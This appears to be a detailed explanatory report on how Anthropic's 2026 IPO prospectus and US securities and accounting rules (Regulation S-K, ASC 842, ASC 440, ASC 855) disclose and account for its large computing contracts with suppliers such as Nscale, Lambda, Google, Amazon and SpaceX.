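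The SEC estimated that dropping the table would save an average of two hours per S-1. Outside professionals do three quarters of the work on that form, so at the SEC's assumed rate of $400 an hour, the saving in fees is about $600. A large company probably saved much more, but the amount is still small compared with hundreds of billions of dollars of commitments. Two SEC commissioners, Allison Herren Lee and Caroline Crenshaw, dissented. BCLP's *SEC Simplifies MD&A and Related Financial Disclosure Requirements* reports that they criticized the removal of the table because they thought it weakened investor protection.

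A company may still publish such a table voluntarily, or it may refer readers to the notes to its financial statements. Deloitte's *Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations (MD&A)* advises companies to consider whether such a reference is enough. An investor may therefore have to assemble the schedule of payments from several notes.

### Items 105 and 404: risks and related persons

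Item 105 requires a company to explain the material factors that make its shares a risky investment. It discourages warnings that could apply to any company, but it does not require probabilities or amounts. Anthropic could warn that some of its suppliers are young companies that have not yet raised the money to build their data centres. Readers who followed the news would think of Nscale, but others would learn of the risk without learning how much of Anthropic's capacity it affected.

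A risk warning has to match what the company already knows. Some federal appeals courts have found it misleading to warn that something "could" happen when it already had. If a supplier had told Anthropic that a site would open six months late, a general warning about possible delays might not have been enough.

Item 404 is stricter, but covers fewer deals. It applies when a related person has a material interest in a deal of more than $120,000, and the company has to give the person's name and the approximate value. Related persons include directors, executive officers, their close relatives and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares. In a registration statement, the company has to disclose such deals from its last three fiscal years.

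Nscale is not known to own any Anthropic shares, so the contract probably falls outside Item 404. The rule could matter more for suppliers that have invested in Anthropic, but many of them hold non-voting shares. Anthropic describes the holders of its non-voting Class N stock as mainly strategic business partners. Since the 5% test counts only voting shares, a supplier could own a large part of the company through Class N stock without becoming a related person.

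### Item 601(b)(10): contracts as exhibits

Item 601(b)(10) is the only rule that can make the contract itself public. It requires a company to attach its material contracts to the registration statement as exhibits, but the company can usually leave out those made in the ordinary course of business. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), a contract is ordinary course if it is of a kind that "ordinarily accompanies" the company's business. Renting computers almost certainly qualifies for an AI company, even at $44.6 billion, because the test depends on the kind of contract, not its size.

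The company must still file an ordinary-course contract in four cases, unless the contract is immaterial:

- **A party to the contract is an insider, an underwriter or a shareholder named in the registration statement.** This probably does not apply to Nscale. It could apply to a supplier such as Google if the prospectus names it as a shareholder, and here non-voting shares would not exempt it.
- **The company's business substantially depends on the contract.** One example in the rule is a continuing contract to buy "the major part" of the goods or services the company needs.
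- **The company is buying or selling property or equipment for more than 15% of the value of its fixed assets.** Anthropic is renting, so this probably does not apply.
- **The contract is a material lease of property described in the registration statement.** This depends on whether the contract is a lease and on how the prospectus describes the data centre.

The second case is the most likely to cause disagreement. The Nscale contract makes up 5% of Anthropic's computing commitments, well short of the major part. Even Amazon's, at more than $100 billion, is only about 11%. A company that splits its orders among many suppliers may therefore not have to file any of the contracts on this ground, however large they are.

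The percentage alone does not determine whether a company depends on a supplier. A company might depend on a small supplier because nobody else can provide the same chips, or because it has no other capacity coming in a particular year. The company's lawyers judge this first, and SEC staff can challenge their judgement.

Nscale has a much weaker argument than Anthropic for leaving their contract out of its exhibits, because Anthropic accounts for up to 43% of Nscale's contract value. Anthropic's investors may therefore need to read Nscale's filings to find the contract.

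### What a company may black out

A company that files a contract may redact a term if the term is immaterial and the company actually treats it as private. It must mark each redaction with brackets and state on the first page that it has removed information. It may also leave out whole schedules that contain no material information, as long as it lists what they cover.

In a computing contract, a company could most easily justify redacting the price per chip, the discounts for larger orders, the technical specifications and perhaps the penalties for late delivery. The total price and the right to cancel are harder to justify redacting, because investors need them to estimate what the company may owe. A penalty could also become material if the supplier is likely to be late.

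Companies once had to ask the SEC for confidential treatment when they filed a redacted contract. Since April 2019, they have been able to redact without asking first, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2019). SEC staff can still ask for the full text and the company's reasons, and can make the company restore terms it was not entitled to remove. The law firm Skadden (2024) advises companies to request confidential treatment for the full copy while the staff have it, and to ask for its return or destruction afterwards. The staff may therefore have read a price that was redacted from the public filing.

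### Drafts and comment letters

By statute, smaller "emerging growth companies" must make the S-1 and earlier drafts public at least 15 days before the road show. Anthropic did not tick the emerging growth company box on its S-1, but the SEC's staff offer larger companies a confidential review on similar terms.

Fifteen days is a short time for a document of this size, and the waiting period does not restart when a company amends its filing. Anthropic added its third-quarter results only eight days before the road show and sixteen days before it set the price.

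The drafts are useful mainly because readers can compare them to see which sentences about suppliers a company added, removed or made more precise during the review. The 1 June draft doesn't help with the Nscale contract, since the deal wasn't reported until late August, but later versions might show how Anthropic added it to the text.

The reasons for such changes are often in the comment letters, in which SEC staff question the company about its filing. The staff publish these letters and the company's replies no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. Anthropic's registration took effect on 18 November. The twentieth business day, allowing for Thanksgiving, is 17 December, so the letters were not yet due on 5 December, and none seem to have been published by then.

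The letters between the SEC staff and Anthropic could answer some of the questions that the prospectus leaves open. If the staff asked why Anthropic had not filed a particular contract, the reply should explain why the company did not think it substantially depended on that supplier. The staff may also have challenged redactions. But the published letters can be redacted too, because a company may ask the SEC to keep parts of its replies confidential.

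### Liability for mistakes and omissions

Buyers can sue a company over its registration statement even if the SEC has reviewed it. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets them sue if the document misstated a material fact when it took effect, or left out one that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them or was careless. Directors, the officers who signed and the underwriters are also liable, but can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly.

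If an investor bought Anthropic shares at the offering price of $83 and sold them at $60 before suing over an undisclosed commitment, the claim would be worth up to $23 a share. Anthropic could reduce that amount by showing that some or all of the fall had another cause. A $23 fall across the 1.127 billion shares in the public sale would total almost $26 billion.

Section 11 gives investors more protection against a company's silence than they have in ordinary trading later. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors alleged that a company had failed to make a disclosure required by Item 303. The Supreme Court held that silence alone did not violate the part of the main antifraud rule that covers misleading statements. The Court contrasted that rule with Section 11, which expressly covers the omission of material facts that a company was required to include.

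Liability can discourage detail. If Anthropic had given an opening date for every data centre, a disappointed buyer of its shares could have quoted any of those dates in court. Congress gave forecasts some protection from lawsuits in 1995 but excluded those made in initial public offerings. A careful lawyer will therefore want the material facts in the prospectus but may resist a precise forecast that no rule requires.

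### Does a filing have to reveal each deal?

Securities law often doesn't require a company to disclose a contract separately. Nscale's contract is material in amount, so Anthropic had to account for it somewhere, but Item 303 could have allowed Anthropic to include it in a total. The risk factors could have described the weakness of some suppliers without naming them, and Anthropic could probably have left the contract itself out of the exhibits as ordinary business.

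*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, pointed out that the two largest deals appear in the suppliers' filings only within totals or under general descriptions. Google's contract is included in a cloud backlog of hundreds of billions of dollars, and Amazon referred to an "amended commercial arrangement". SpaceX's prospectus, by contrast, describes its agreement with Anthropic, which runs until May 2029, and gives the price.

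Yet the SpaceX contract costs $15 billion a year, about twice as much as Nscale's, so large contracts can appear by name too. Disclosure depends on how important a contract is to the company that files, and a deal that would dominate Nscale's accounts can be one of many at Google.

Even a total may need interpretation. After Anthropic's public filing, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The first figure covers only leases, which probably explains most of the difference. A reader could not have learned from either figure what Anthropic had promised Nscale.

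A company cannot use a total to create a false impression. If most of its capacity for 2028 depended on one supplier that was running out of money, a total that made the supply look secure could be misleading, and the supplier's name might well be material. The rules don't guarantee that the public will see each deal, but they can require a company to identify one if it is important enough.

### How much detail investors should get

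Investors have good reasons to want more than a total. Two companies might each owe $100 billion, but one could have ten suppliers and the right to cancel half its orders, while the other depends on a single unfinished site. Standard tables also make companies easier to compare and leave management less room to decide that an awkward fact is immaterial. The SEC cited a 2019 study by Acito, Burks and Johnson that examined how managers defended accounting errors when SEC staff questioned them. The managers applied some of the criteria for materiality inconsistently and sometimes left out factors that would have made the errors look more serious.

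But disclosure can also harm a company by telling competitors too much. Wilhelm and Byrne note that the contracts companies have to file often contain sensitive information. If Anthropic published what it paid per chip, other AI companies could estimate its costs, and other suppliers would know what price to ask for. Nscale's other customers could demand the same terms. Anthropic's shareholders would bear some of the harm through higher computing bills.

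A second argument for less disclosure is that readers miss important facts in very long documents. DLA Piper's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K* (2026) describes this as one of Atkins's reasons for the review. Some evidence supports it. Alastair Lawrence's study of 78,000 households, which the SEC also cited, found that individuals invested more in companies with clear and concise disclosures. The data came from the 1990s, though, and short disclosures can still be specific, as when a four-column table replaces several pages of text.

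SEC Chair Atkins wants Regulation S-K to return to a focus on materiality. *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (2026) reports more than 100 comment letters, a few of which recommended a materiality condition for all of Regulation S-K. Such a condition would make little difference to the disclosure of a computing contract, because the rules on cash needs, risks and exhibits already have one. The SEC's proposal of 13 November is about executive pay and is not final. Existing requirements remain in effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

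The two sides disagree more about disclosing unit prices than about disclosing most of what an investor needs. A company could publish its payments by year, how much of them it can cancel, and the names of its largest suppliers without revealing the price of a chip. Hiding the unit price may not achieve much for large deals. Outsiders could calculate a price of about $16 million per megawatt-year from the total value, capacity and length of Nscale's contract.

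## How a computing contract appears in the accounts

Two contracts with the same supplier, price and length can look very different in a customer's accounts. If the customer leases particular computers, the future rent goes on its balance sheet once the lease begins. In a service contract, the customer buys an amount of computing and the supplier chooses the machines, so the payments for future use normally stay off the balance sheet. For a contract the size of Nscale's, the difference in reported liabilities is roughly $35 billion.

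The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the American accounting standards and numbers them by topic in its Accounting Standards Codification (ASC). ASC 842 covers leases, ASC 440 covers commitments, and ASC 855 covers events after the accounts close.

### Lease or service

Under ASC 842, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control of an identified asset for a period of time.

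The asset can be a building, one floor of it or a set of servers, but it has to be physically distinct. A fifth of the capacity of a shared computing cluster normally fails this test, because that share isn't tied to particular machines. A contract also fails if the supplier could in practice substitute other equipment throughout the contract and would benefit from doing so. Replacing a broken chip does not count as substitution.

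To control an asset, the customer must receive substantially all of the economic benefit from its use, and must decide how and for what purpose it is used. The customer does not have to operate the machines itself. In one of FASB's examples, a customer rents an identified server for three years, and the supplier installs and repairs it. This is a lease because the customer decides which data to store on the server and how to fit it into its business. In a companion example, a telecoms company provides network services through servers that it configures and can replace, and the customer is only buying a service.

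Chips in a dedicated building look more like the rented server. Anthropic will have all of Monarch's first building, so the equipment is distinct and no other customer will benefit from it. Nscale will run the site, but Anthropic presumably decides which models to train there. Nscale could hardly move the work elsewhere, since it has promised most of its other capacity to other customers.

Still, the answer depends on contract terms that may not be public. If Nscale promises only a quantity of computing, assigns jobs to machines itself and may sell idle hours to others, Anthropic is buying a service. A contract's title does not determine the answer. SpaceX's contract with Anthropic is called a "cloud services agreement", yet Augment described it as exclusive access to a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

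A contract can also contain both a lease and a service. Anthropic's payments to Nscale will cover electricity and staff as well as chips. A customer may separate out the services and record a liability only for the lease, or treat the whole contract as a lease. If services made up a third of the price, separating them would cut the liability by a third.

Contracts for a building alone are simpler to account for. Under ASC 842, the tenant discloses the lease as a commitment in a note until the landlord hands over the space, then records it as a liability. The newsletter capefearadvisors found one such lease with Anthropic as the tenant, a 20-year agreement for about 401 megawatts at a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, with delivery from late 2027.

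A guarantee follows different accounting rules. Anthropic has guaranteed another company's power contract for up to $500 million, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Anthropic pays nothing unless that company defaults, so the notes give the maximum, while the balance sheet normally carries a much smaller estimate of the guarantee's value.

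### One contract from signing to exit

Suppose an AI company signs a noncancelable contract in August 2026 for six years of computing from 1 January 2028. It will pay $7.5 billion at the end of each year, or $45 billion in total. This is a simplified version of the Nscale contract, which starts a little earlier and probably has monthly payments.

| Date | Payments still to come | Liability if a service | Liability if a lease | Expense for the year |
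|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2026 | $45.0bn | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 31 December 2027 | $45.0bn | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 January 2028 | $45.0bn | $0 | $35.7bn | – |
| 31 December 2028 | $37.5bn | $0 | $30.8bn | $7.5bn |
| 31 December 2029 | $30.0bn | $0 | $25.4bn | $7.5bn |
| 31 December 2030 | $22.5bn | $0 | $19.7bn | $7.5bn |
| 31 December 2031 | $15.0bn | $0 | $13.6bn | $7.5bn |
| 31 December 2032 | $7.5bn | $0 | $7.0bn | $7.5bn |
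| 31 December 2033 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $7.5bn |

**At signing,** the contract appears only in the notes. If it is a lease that creates significant rights and obligations, ASC 842 requires the company to describe it there.

If the contract is for a service, ASC 440 requires the company to disclose the total and the amounts for each of the next five years only if the contract is noncancelable or nearly so, has more than a year to run, and was part of arranging the finance for the supplier's facilities. Nscale's contract could well qualify, since Nscale has to borrow against it. A contract that fails one of these conditions may not have to be disclosed, a gap the SEC acknowledged when it abolished its table of obligations.

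The accounts usually stay the same while the customer waits for delivery. But any money it hands over early becomes an asset rather than an expense. Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for the benefit of the chip maker Broadcom in April 2026, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report from 1 October, before the prospectus was public. The accounts also change if the customer controls the building during construction, for example because it can buy the unfinished building at any time. In that case, it has to account for the construction as if it were the owner.

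**When the computers become available,** a lease begins, even if the customer has not run anything on them yet. The company records a liability equal to the present value of the rent. This is the sum that, invested that day at a chosen discount rate, would cover every payment. At 7% the calculation is:

$7.5bn × (1 − 1.07⁻⁶) ÷ 0.07 = $35.7bn

The payment due at the end of 2028 contributes $7.0 billion to the liability, and the last one only $5.0 billion. The company also records an asset of $35.7 billion for its right to use the computers, so its net worth does not change. If the data centre opens hall by hall, each hall adds its share of the liability and the asset when it opens.

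ASC 842 requires the customer to use the interest rate built into the lease if it can work that rate out. Otherwise the customer uses the rate at which it could borrow a similar amount against collateral for a similar period. The 7% here is an assumption, but recent loans suggest it is reasonable. Lenders financing chips for Anthropic accepted 5.75% on debt with Broadcom's support and 8.5% on debt without it, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The liability would be $37.2 billion at 5.75% and $34.2 billion at 8.5%, so a company with weaker credit reports a smaller liability for the same rent.

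**As the company uses the computers,** it records $7.5 billion of expense a year, or $625 million a month, if the contract is a service or an operating lease, which resembles ordinary rent. The expense is different for a finance lease, which resembles buying the equipment with a loan. A lease is a finance lease if, for example, it lasts for most of the equipment's useful life. Six years is probably most of an AI chip's useful life, so the chips at Monarch might well qualify, but the building would not.

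If the whole example were a finance lease, the company would write off about $6.0 billion of the asset each year and pay interest on top, falling from $2.5 billion in 2028 to $0.5 billion in 2033. The six-year cost would still be $45 billion, but more of it would fall in the early years. Because interest is deducted after operating profit, operating profit would be about $1.5 billion a year higher than with an operating lease, for the same computers at the same price. Anyone comparing the operating profits of two AI companies therefore needs to know which kind of lease each has.

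**If the company stops using the computers early,** it may have to record a large loss. At the end of 2030 it would still owe $22.5 billion, with a present value of $19.7 billion. If the contract is a service and the company cannot pass the capacity on to anyone, it records a $19.7 billion liability and an equal loss when it stops using the computers. If the contract is an operating lease, the liability is already on the balance sheet, and the loss comes from writing off the matching asset. Profit falls by about the same amount in both cases, but with a lease, investors would have seen the liability for three years.

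A right to end a contract early can change these numbers more than whether the contract is a lease or a service. SpaceX and Anthropic can each end their contract on 90 days' notice, according to capefearadvisors. The contract would cost Anthropic $40 billion at the full price from October 2026 to May 2029, but Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time. If neither side would face a significant penalty for ending the contract, ASC 842 counts only the notice period as the lease term, and a company may keep leases of 12 months or less off its balance sheet. A contract for $15 billion a year might therefore create no lease liability, although each month's payment would still be an expense.

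### Contracts signed after the accounts close

The financial statements in Anthropic's October prospectus ended on 30 June, and the Nscale and Lambda contracts came in August. ASC 855 sets out how a company must treat events between the end of a reporting period and the publication of its accounts.

How Anthropic accounts for an event after the end of June depends on whether the event is evidence of conditions that already existed then. If a customer that owed Anthropic money in June went bankrupt in July, Anthropic would normally have to reduce its June figures, since the customer was probably already in trouble. A contract signed in August does not change the June figures, because the obligation did not exist in June. But the company has to describe the contract in a note, with an estimate of its financial effect if possible, when leaving it out would mislead readers. FASB gives significant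 new commitments as an example.

Anthropic's filing gave a total for agreements signed or amended after 30 June. According to Global Data Center Hub, these added about $245 billion of minimum obligations. If that total includes the Nscale and Lambda contracts at full value, they make up about a third of it. A reader who looked only at the commitments as of 30 June would have missed both contracts.

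Both contracts belong in a table dated 30 September, as ordinary commitments. The amendment of 10 November gave amounts as of 30 September for the next 12 months, for the period to the end of 2030, and for 2031 to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The $45 billion contract in the example would add nothing to the first 12 months, $22.5 billion to the years up to 2030 and $22.5 billion to the years after. The new deal that Nscale and Anthropic were discussing in October would not be in the September table, even if they had signed it before the shares went on sale, because it would have been a later event.

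### The company that buys Google's chips for Anthropic

Anthropic can also use chips that another company has borrowed money to buy. In late May two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, were arranging about $36 billion of debt to buy Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, and lease them to Anthropic. The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026) pointed out that the loan would not be on Anthropic's balance sheet. This is off-balance-sheet financing, in which a company uses an asset while somebody else owns it and owes the debt.

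The deal closed in early June at about $35 billion, according to Capacity's *Inside the $35bn deal* (2026). The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic* also reported the closing. The final debt was $34.5 billion.

The borrower is AI XPV Platform, a special purpose vehicle (a company set up for a single transaction). Epoch AI explained that the vehicle borrows from investors, buys racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It uses the rent to repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Broadcom then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion, but not losses on the other $4.5 billion.

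Anthropic could have to include this debt in its accounts even though it did not borrow the money. After Enron used special purpose vehicles to conceal debts, FASB tightened the rules. A company now has to include a vehicle's debts in its own accounts if it controls the decisions that most affect the vehicle's results and could bear significant losses or receive significant gains from it. Anthropic decides what the chips compute. But investors and Broadcom would bear much of the loss if the racks proved to be worth too little, and Broadcom has important rights over them after a default. This supports leaving the vehicle's debt out of Anthropic's accounts, although other contract terms could matter.

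Under ASC 842, which has applied to public companies since 2019, a customer must record a lease of more than a year on its balance sheet. The previous standard let customers keep an operating lease off the balance sheet for the whole term. Suppose Anthropic's rent repays all $34.5 billion over five years at an average interest rate of 6%. Anthropic would pay about $8.2 billion a year, or $41 billion in total. If all the racks arrived together, it would report the present value of those payments as a lease liability. At a discount rate of 6%, the liability would be $34.5 billion, as large as the debt Anthropic had avoided. At 8.5%, it would be $32.3 billion.

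The racks arrive gradually. Epoch AI expected lenders to release the money in about 16 stages, with about $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. Very little of the lease can have been on Anthropic's balance sheet on 30 June 2026, because the deal had closed only a few weeks earlier. The rest belonged with Anthropic's signed leases that had not yet begun, which Global Data Center Hub put at about $321.4 billion on that date.

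The prospectus describes an approach called Anthropic Direct, in which Anthropic leases chips directly and has other companies host them in dedicated facilities. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the prospectus's exhibits include a chip lease with the prices blacked out.

The exhibits also show how rent can turn into ordinary debt. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash for chip rent. When Anthropic pays a bill this way, its lease liability falls and its debt rises by the same amount. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying it. A $1 billion note left outstanding for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. According to KSL, the notes could cover about a third of a $125.2 billion, five-year lease of TPU capacity,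 and Broadcom may be able to convert them into shares. Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its IPO.

A default on that lease could also make much of the rent due immediately, just as Anthropic might lose access to the $42 billion. A payment schedule cannot show this risk because it lists every payment by its normal due date.

A second, larger vehicle followed on 26 October, the day the prospectus became public. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes $63 billion of financing to buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. It presents the deal as part of an existing supply agreement. Adding the $63 billion to Anthropic's chip leases would therefore probably count the same computers twice, once as the vehicle's debt and once as the rent that repays it.

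### Do these structures hide debt?

*Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* argues that AI companies want to keep data centre costs off their balance sheets because IPO investors like high future profits and low future debt. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, a tiny amount compared with the leases it had signed. Someone who read only the balance sheet could easily conclude that the company needed little equipment.

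But the companies have other reasons to use a vehicle. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualized revenue in November 2025, when it announced $50 billion of infrastructure spending. It could not have paid for that from its own income. Lenders also want the racks, the lease and the debt in one company, so that they know what they can claim and who gets paid first. The payments still appear in the notes to the accounts, where an investor can add them to Anthropic's other obligations.

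Once the equipment has arrived, the lease liability is on the balance sheet, and ASC 842 requires the company to disclose the rent due in each of the next five years and the total for later years.

According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic orders computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, and during that time the lease appears only in the notes. ASC 842 requires a yearly schedule of payments for leases on the balance sheet but not for leases that have not begun, so investors are entitled to less detail about the latter. Anthropic's table of amounts by period provides some of the missing detail, but its last period covers 15 years.

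Several of Anthropic's power and data centre contracts pass on the supplier's fuel costs without a limit. Because these costs are not known in advance, neither a lease liability nor a table of fixed or minimum payments includes them. If the price of natural gas doubled, Anthropic's bills would rise but both figures would stay the same.

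## What Anthropic's prospectus said about its commitments

Anthropic named both Nscale and Lambda in its prospectus. The analyst Nick Patience put the contracts at up to $44.6 billion for Nscale and $34.9 billion for Lambda, or $79.5 billion together. The press had reported $80 billion in August, with TNW giving $45 billion for Nscale and CNA $35 billion for Lambda, so those figures were right to within rounding. The two contracts make up a little under 9% of the $900.9 billion of commitments in the amendment of 10 November.

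The contracts with Lambda and Nscale are much less certain than the August reports suggested, because both depend on things the two companies had not done when Anthropic's shares began trading.

### The conditions on the two contracts

Citing the amendment of 2 November, the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reported in *Anthropic, Amended* that Nscale has a "best efforts" obligation to obtain financing for its building. Nscale must therefore try hard to raise the money, but it does not promise to succeed. If lenders turn it down, Anthropic may get no capacity in West Virginia and have little claim to compensation, though it would presumably owe Nscale nothing.

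The same amendment made $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda conditional on Lambda securing a data centre lease. On 19 November, the first day of trading, Patience wrote that Lambda had missed a lease deadline and that Anthropic may now end the contract.

The lease is probably for the Texas site. If Nvidia rents that site from Hut 8, as the Wall Street Journal reported, Lambda needs Nvidia's agreement to use it. Nvidia was becoming more cautious about such arrangements. According to Patience, Nvidia said in the week of the listing that its support for neoclouds would be "disciplined and selective", and that its commitments would apply only once a neocloud had its own financing and working capacity. That condition makes it harder for a neocloud to use Nvidia's support to get financing.

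Borrowing without such support is expensive. Patience put the yield on unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, another neocloud, at around 15%. At that rate, interest on the $30 billion that Nscale still needs would be $4.5 billion a year, about three fifths of what Anthropic would pay for the building. Nscale should pay less because it could offer lenders the chips and the contract as security, but the comparison gives an idea of how thin its margin is.

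Anthropic might not use a right to end the Lambda contract, because it is short of computing power. It could instead give Lambda more time, perhaps in return for a lower price.

### Who names whom

It is less clear whether Anthropic filed the contracts themselves. The October S-1 came with 33 exhibits, and the ones Rijo singled out concern Anthropic's larger partners: the Broadcom notes, $30 billion of funding that Google can tie to revenue targets, and a 12% cap on Amazon's stake. No coverage suggests that the exhibits include the Nscale or Lambda contract, and Anthropic could probably have left both out as contracts made in the ordinary course of business.

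Investors can at least compare some of Anthropic's descriptions with those of its partners. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counted 18 relationships across the November prospectus and all the partners' 2026 SEC filings, counting a supplier that is also a shareholder twice. Anthropic and the partner named each other in only four of them (Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX). Eight were named only in Anthropic's prospectus, four only in the partner's filings, and two in neither.

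Nscale, by far the smallest of those four companies, is among them because Anthropic dominates its order book and Nscale was preparing its own listing. Investors have only Anthropic's description and press reports for the Lambda contract.

### Four totals from one registration

Before October, the public knew about only a fraction of the computing capacity Anthropic had ordered. In a May statement, which the Singaporean investor GIC also published, Anthropic described its largest agreements partly in units of power, with up to five gigawatts from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. The investment firm InterCapital could price only the agreements with Amazon and SpaceX, and put the disclosed total at more than $145 billion.

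The filing then produced several totals within about two weeks. They differ mainly in what they include.

| Published | Total | What it appears to count |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October, Fortune | $542–567 billion | Leases, plus additional Google chips for 2028–2031 |
| 28 October, Mowshowitz | Roughly $800 billion | Probably leases, cloud contracts and SpaceX |
| 2 November, first amendment | $895.4 billion | Purchase and lease commitments of every kind, including conditional ones |
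| 10 November, second amendment | $900.9 billion | The same, with updated amounts |

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), an article in Fortune, gives the lowest total. It adds $417 billion of contracts to the $125–150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for additional capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. If the $417 billion covers only leases, as Hoffman and colleagues reported, Fortune's total omits Anthropic's large cloud contracts, which are purchases of services.

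Forlini also wrote that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of deals on 31 December 2025. That is very unlikely, because Anthropic's annualized revenue was still below $9 billion that November. The date also doesn't fit the later accounts. Global Data Center Hub reported that, as of 30 June 2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. If it had signed $417 billion of leases by December, almost $100 billion of them must have started in the next six months, yet all of Anthropic's computing cost only $5.6 billion in the second quarter.

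A more likely explanation is that 31 December is the date of Anthropic's last annual accounts, whose notes also had to cover important later contracts. A sentence about leases signed "subsequent to December 31, 2025" could easily be misread as saying they were signed on that day. If so, the $417 billion built up over about ten months of 2026.

Mowshowitz read the same document and put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. The $417 billion of leases, the minimum of $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes its three cloud suppliers, and the up to $120.5 billion it owes SpaceX add up to a similar figure, about $814 billion.

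Adding the $79.5 billion for Nscale and Lambda gives $893 billion, close to the $895.4 billion in the first amendment. Some of that closeness must be luck, because the sum leaves out Anthropic's commitments to AMD and Akamai and may count the Nscale and Lambda contracts twice, if they are already among the leases. Still, the sum makes it likely that the published totals cover much the same contracts, and that Anthropic did not order another $330 billion of computing in the week after Fortune's article.

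The commitments rose by a comparatively small $5.5 billion in eight days, from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion. About $0.9 billion of the increase falls due in the first 12 months. EconoTimes described the $900.9 billion as purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing.

### When the payments fall due

The November amendments also included a rough payment schedule. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic expects $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion to fall due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

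| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 – September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 – December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117.2 billion |
| 2031 – 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30.0 billion |

The table is based on the assumption that the $451.6 billion includes the first year. This is consistent with EconoTimes' earlier report, *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026), which put most of the longer-term commitments after 2030.

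Anthropic's bills will therefore average $117 billion a year between late 2027 and the end of 2030, about two thirds more than in the first 12 months. Much of the capacity Anthropic ordered in 2026, including at Nscale's and Lambda's sites, opens in that period.

Anthropic's payments after 2030 average $30 billion a year, but they are probably far higher in 2031 and 2032, because the minimum payments to Microsoft and Google end in the summer of 2033 and the Nscale contract should end a few months later. By the 2040s, Anthropic will mostly be paying for buildings and power that it reserved for up to 20 years.

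An investor who relied only on the prospectus's table of obligations would also miss about two fifths of the near-term cost. The table, which Cape Fear Advisors used to chart the longer-term contracts, shows $5.2 billion for the last quarter of 2026 and $29.2 billion for 2027. If the payments are spread evenly, that is about $27 billion for the year to September 2027. Including leases that have not started and contracts signed after September, the same group of suppliers costs about $45.8 billion in that year.

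### The $213.8 billion that may never fall due

Almost a quarter of the $895.4 billion might never become payable. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic wrote that about $213.8 billion is subject to "exercisable termination rights or contingent conditions prior to commencement". Such conditions, it wrote, include whether the supplier can secure financing, facilities or regulatory approval.

The conditional amount almost certainly includes both the Nscale contract, which depends on financing, and the Lambda contract, which depends on a facility. Together they would make up 37% of it. AMD, the chip maker, probably accounts for some of the remaining $134 billion, because its contract depends on it and Anthropic agreeing on prices, financing and quantities.

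Only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, so the conditions hardly affect what Anthropic has to pay in its first year as a public company. They matter much more for the years when its bills are highest.

If a condition fails, Anthropic saves the money but loses the computers, which it may need by then. The $213.8 billion should therefore reassure anyone who worries that the company has ordered too much, but it is also a measure of how much planned capacity might not arrive, which could leave Anthropic unable to serve its customers.

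How likely that is depends largely on lenders. Elon Musk wrote on X on 25 October that debt markets had almost closed to companies that earn little outside AI data centres, and he predicted that many neoclouds would fail or merge. Musk runs SpaceX, which rents computers to Anthropic and would gain if other suppliers dropped out, but CoreWeave's bond yields suggest that he was at least partly right. However, banks arranged $63 billion for Anthropic's Broadcom chips on 26 October. That money was available because a strong company stood behind the deal, and Nscale and Lambda lack such backing.

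### The main contracts

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic's obligation can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 – July 2033 | No exit reported; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Google, additional chips | $125–150 billion (estimate) | 2028 – 2031 | Not in the table of obligations |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 – April 2036 | A material breach that Amazon fails to fix |
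| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 – June 2033 | Microsoft's breach, or late capacity |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 – 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side, from early 2027 |
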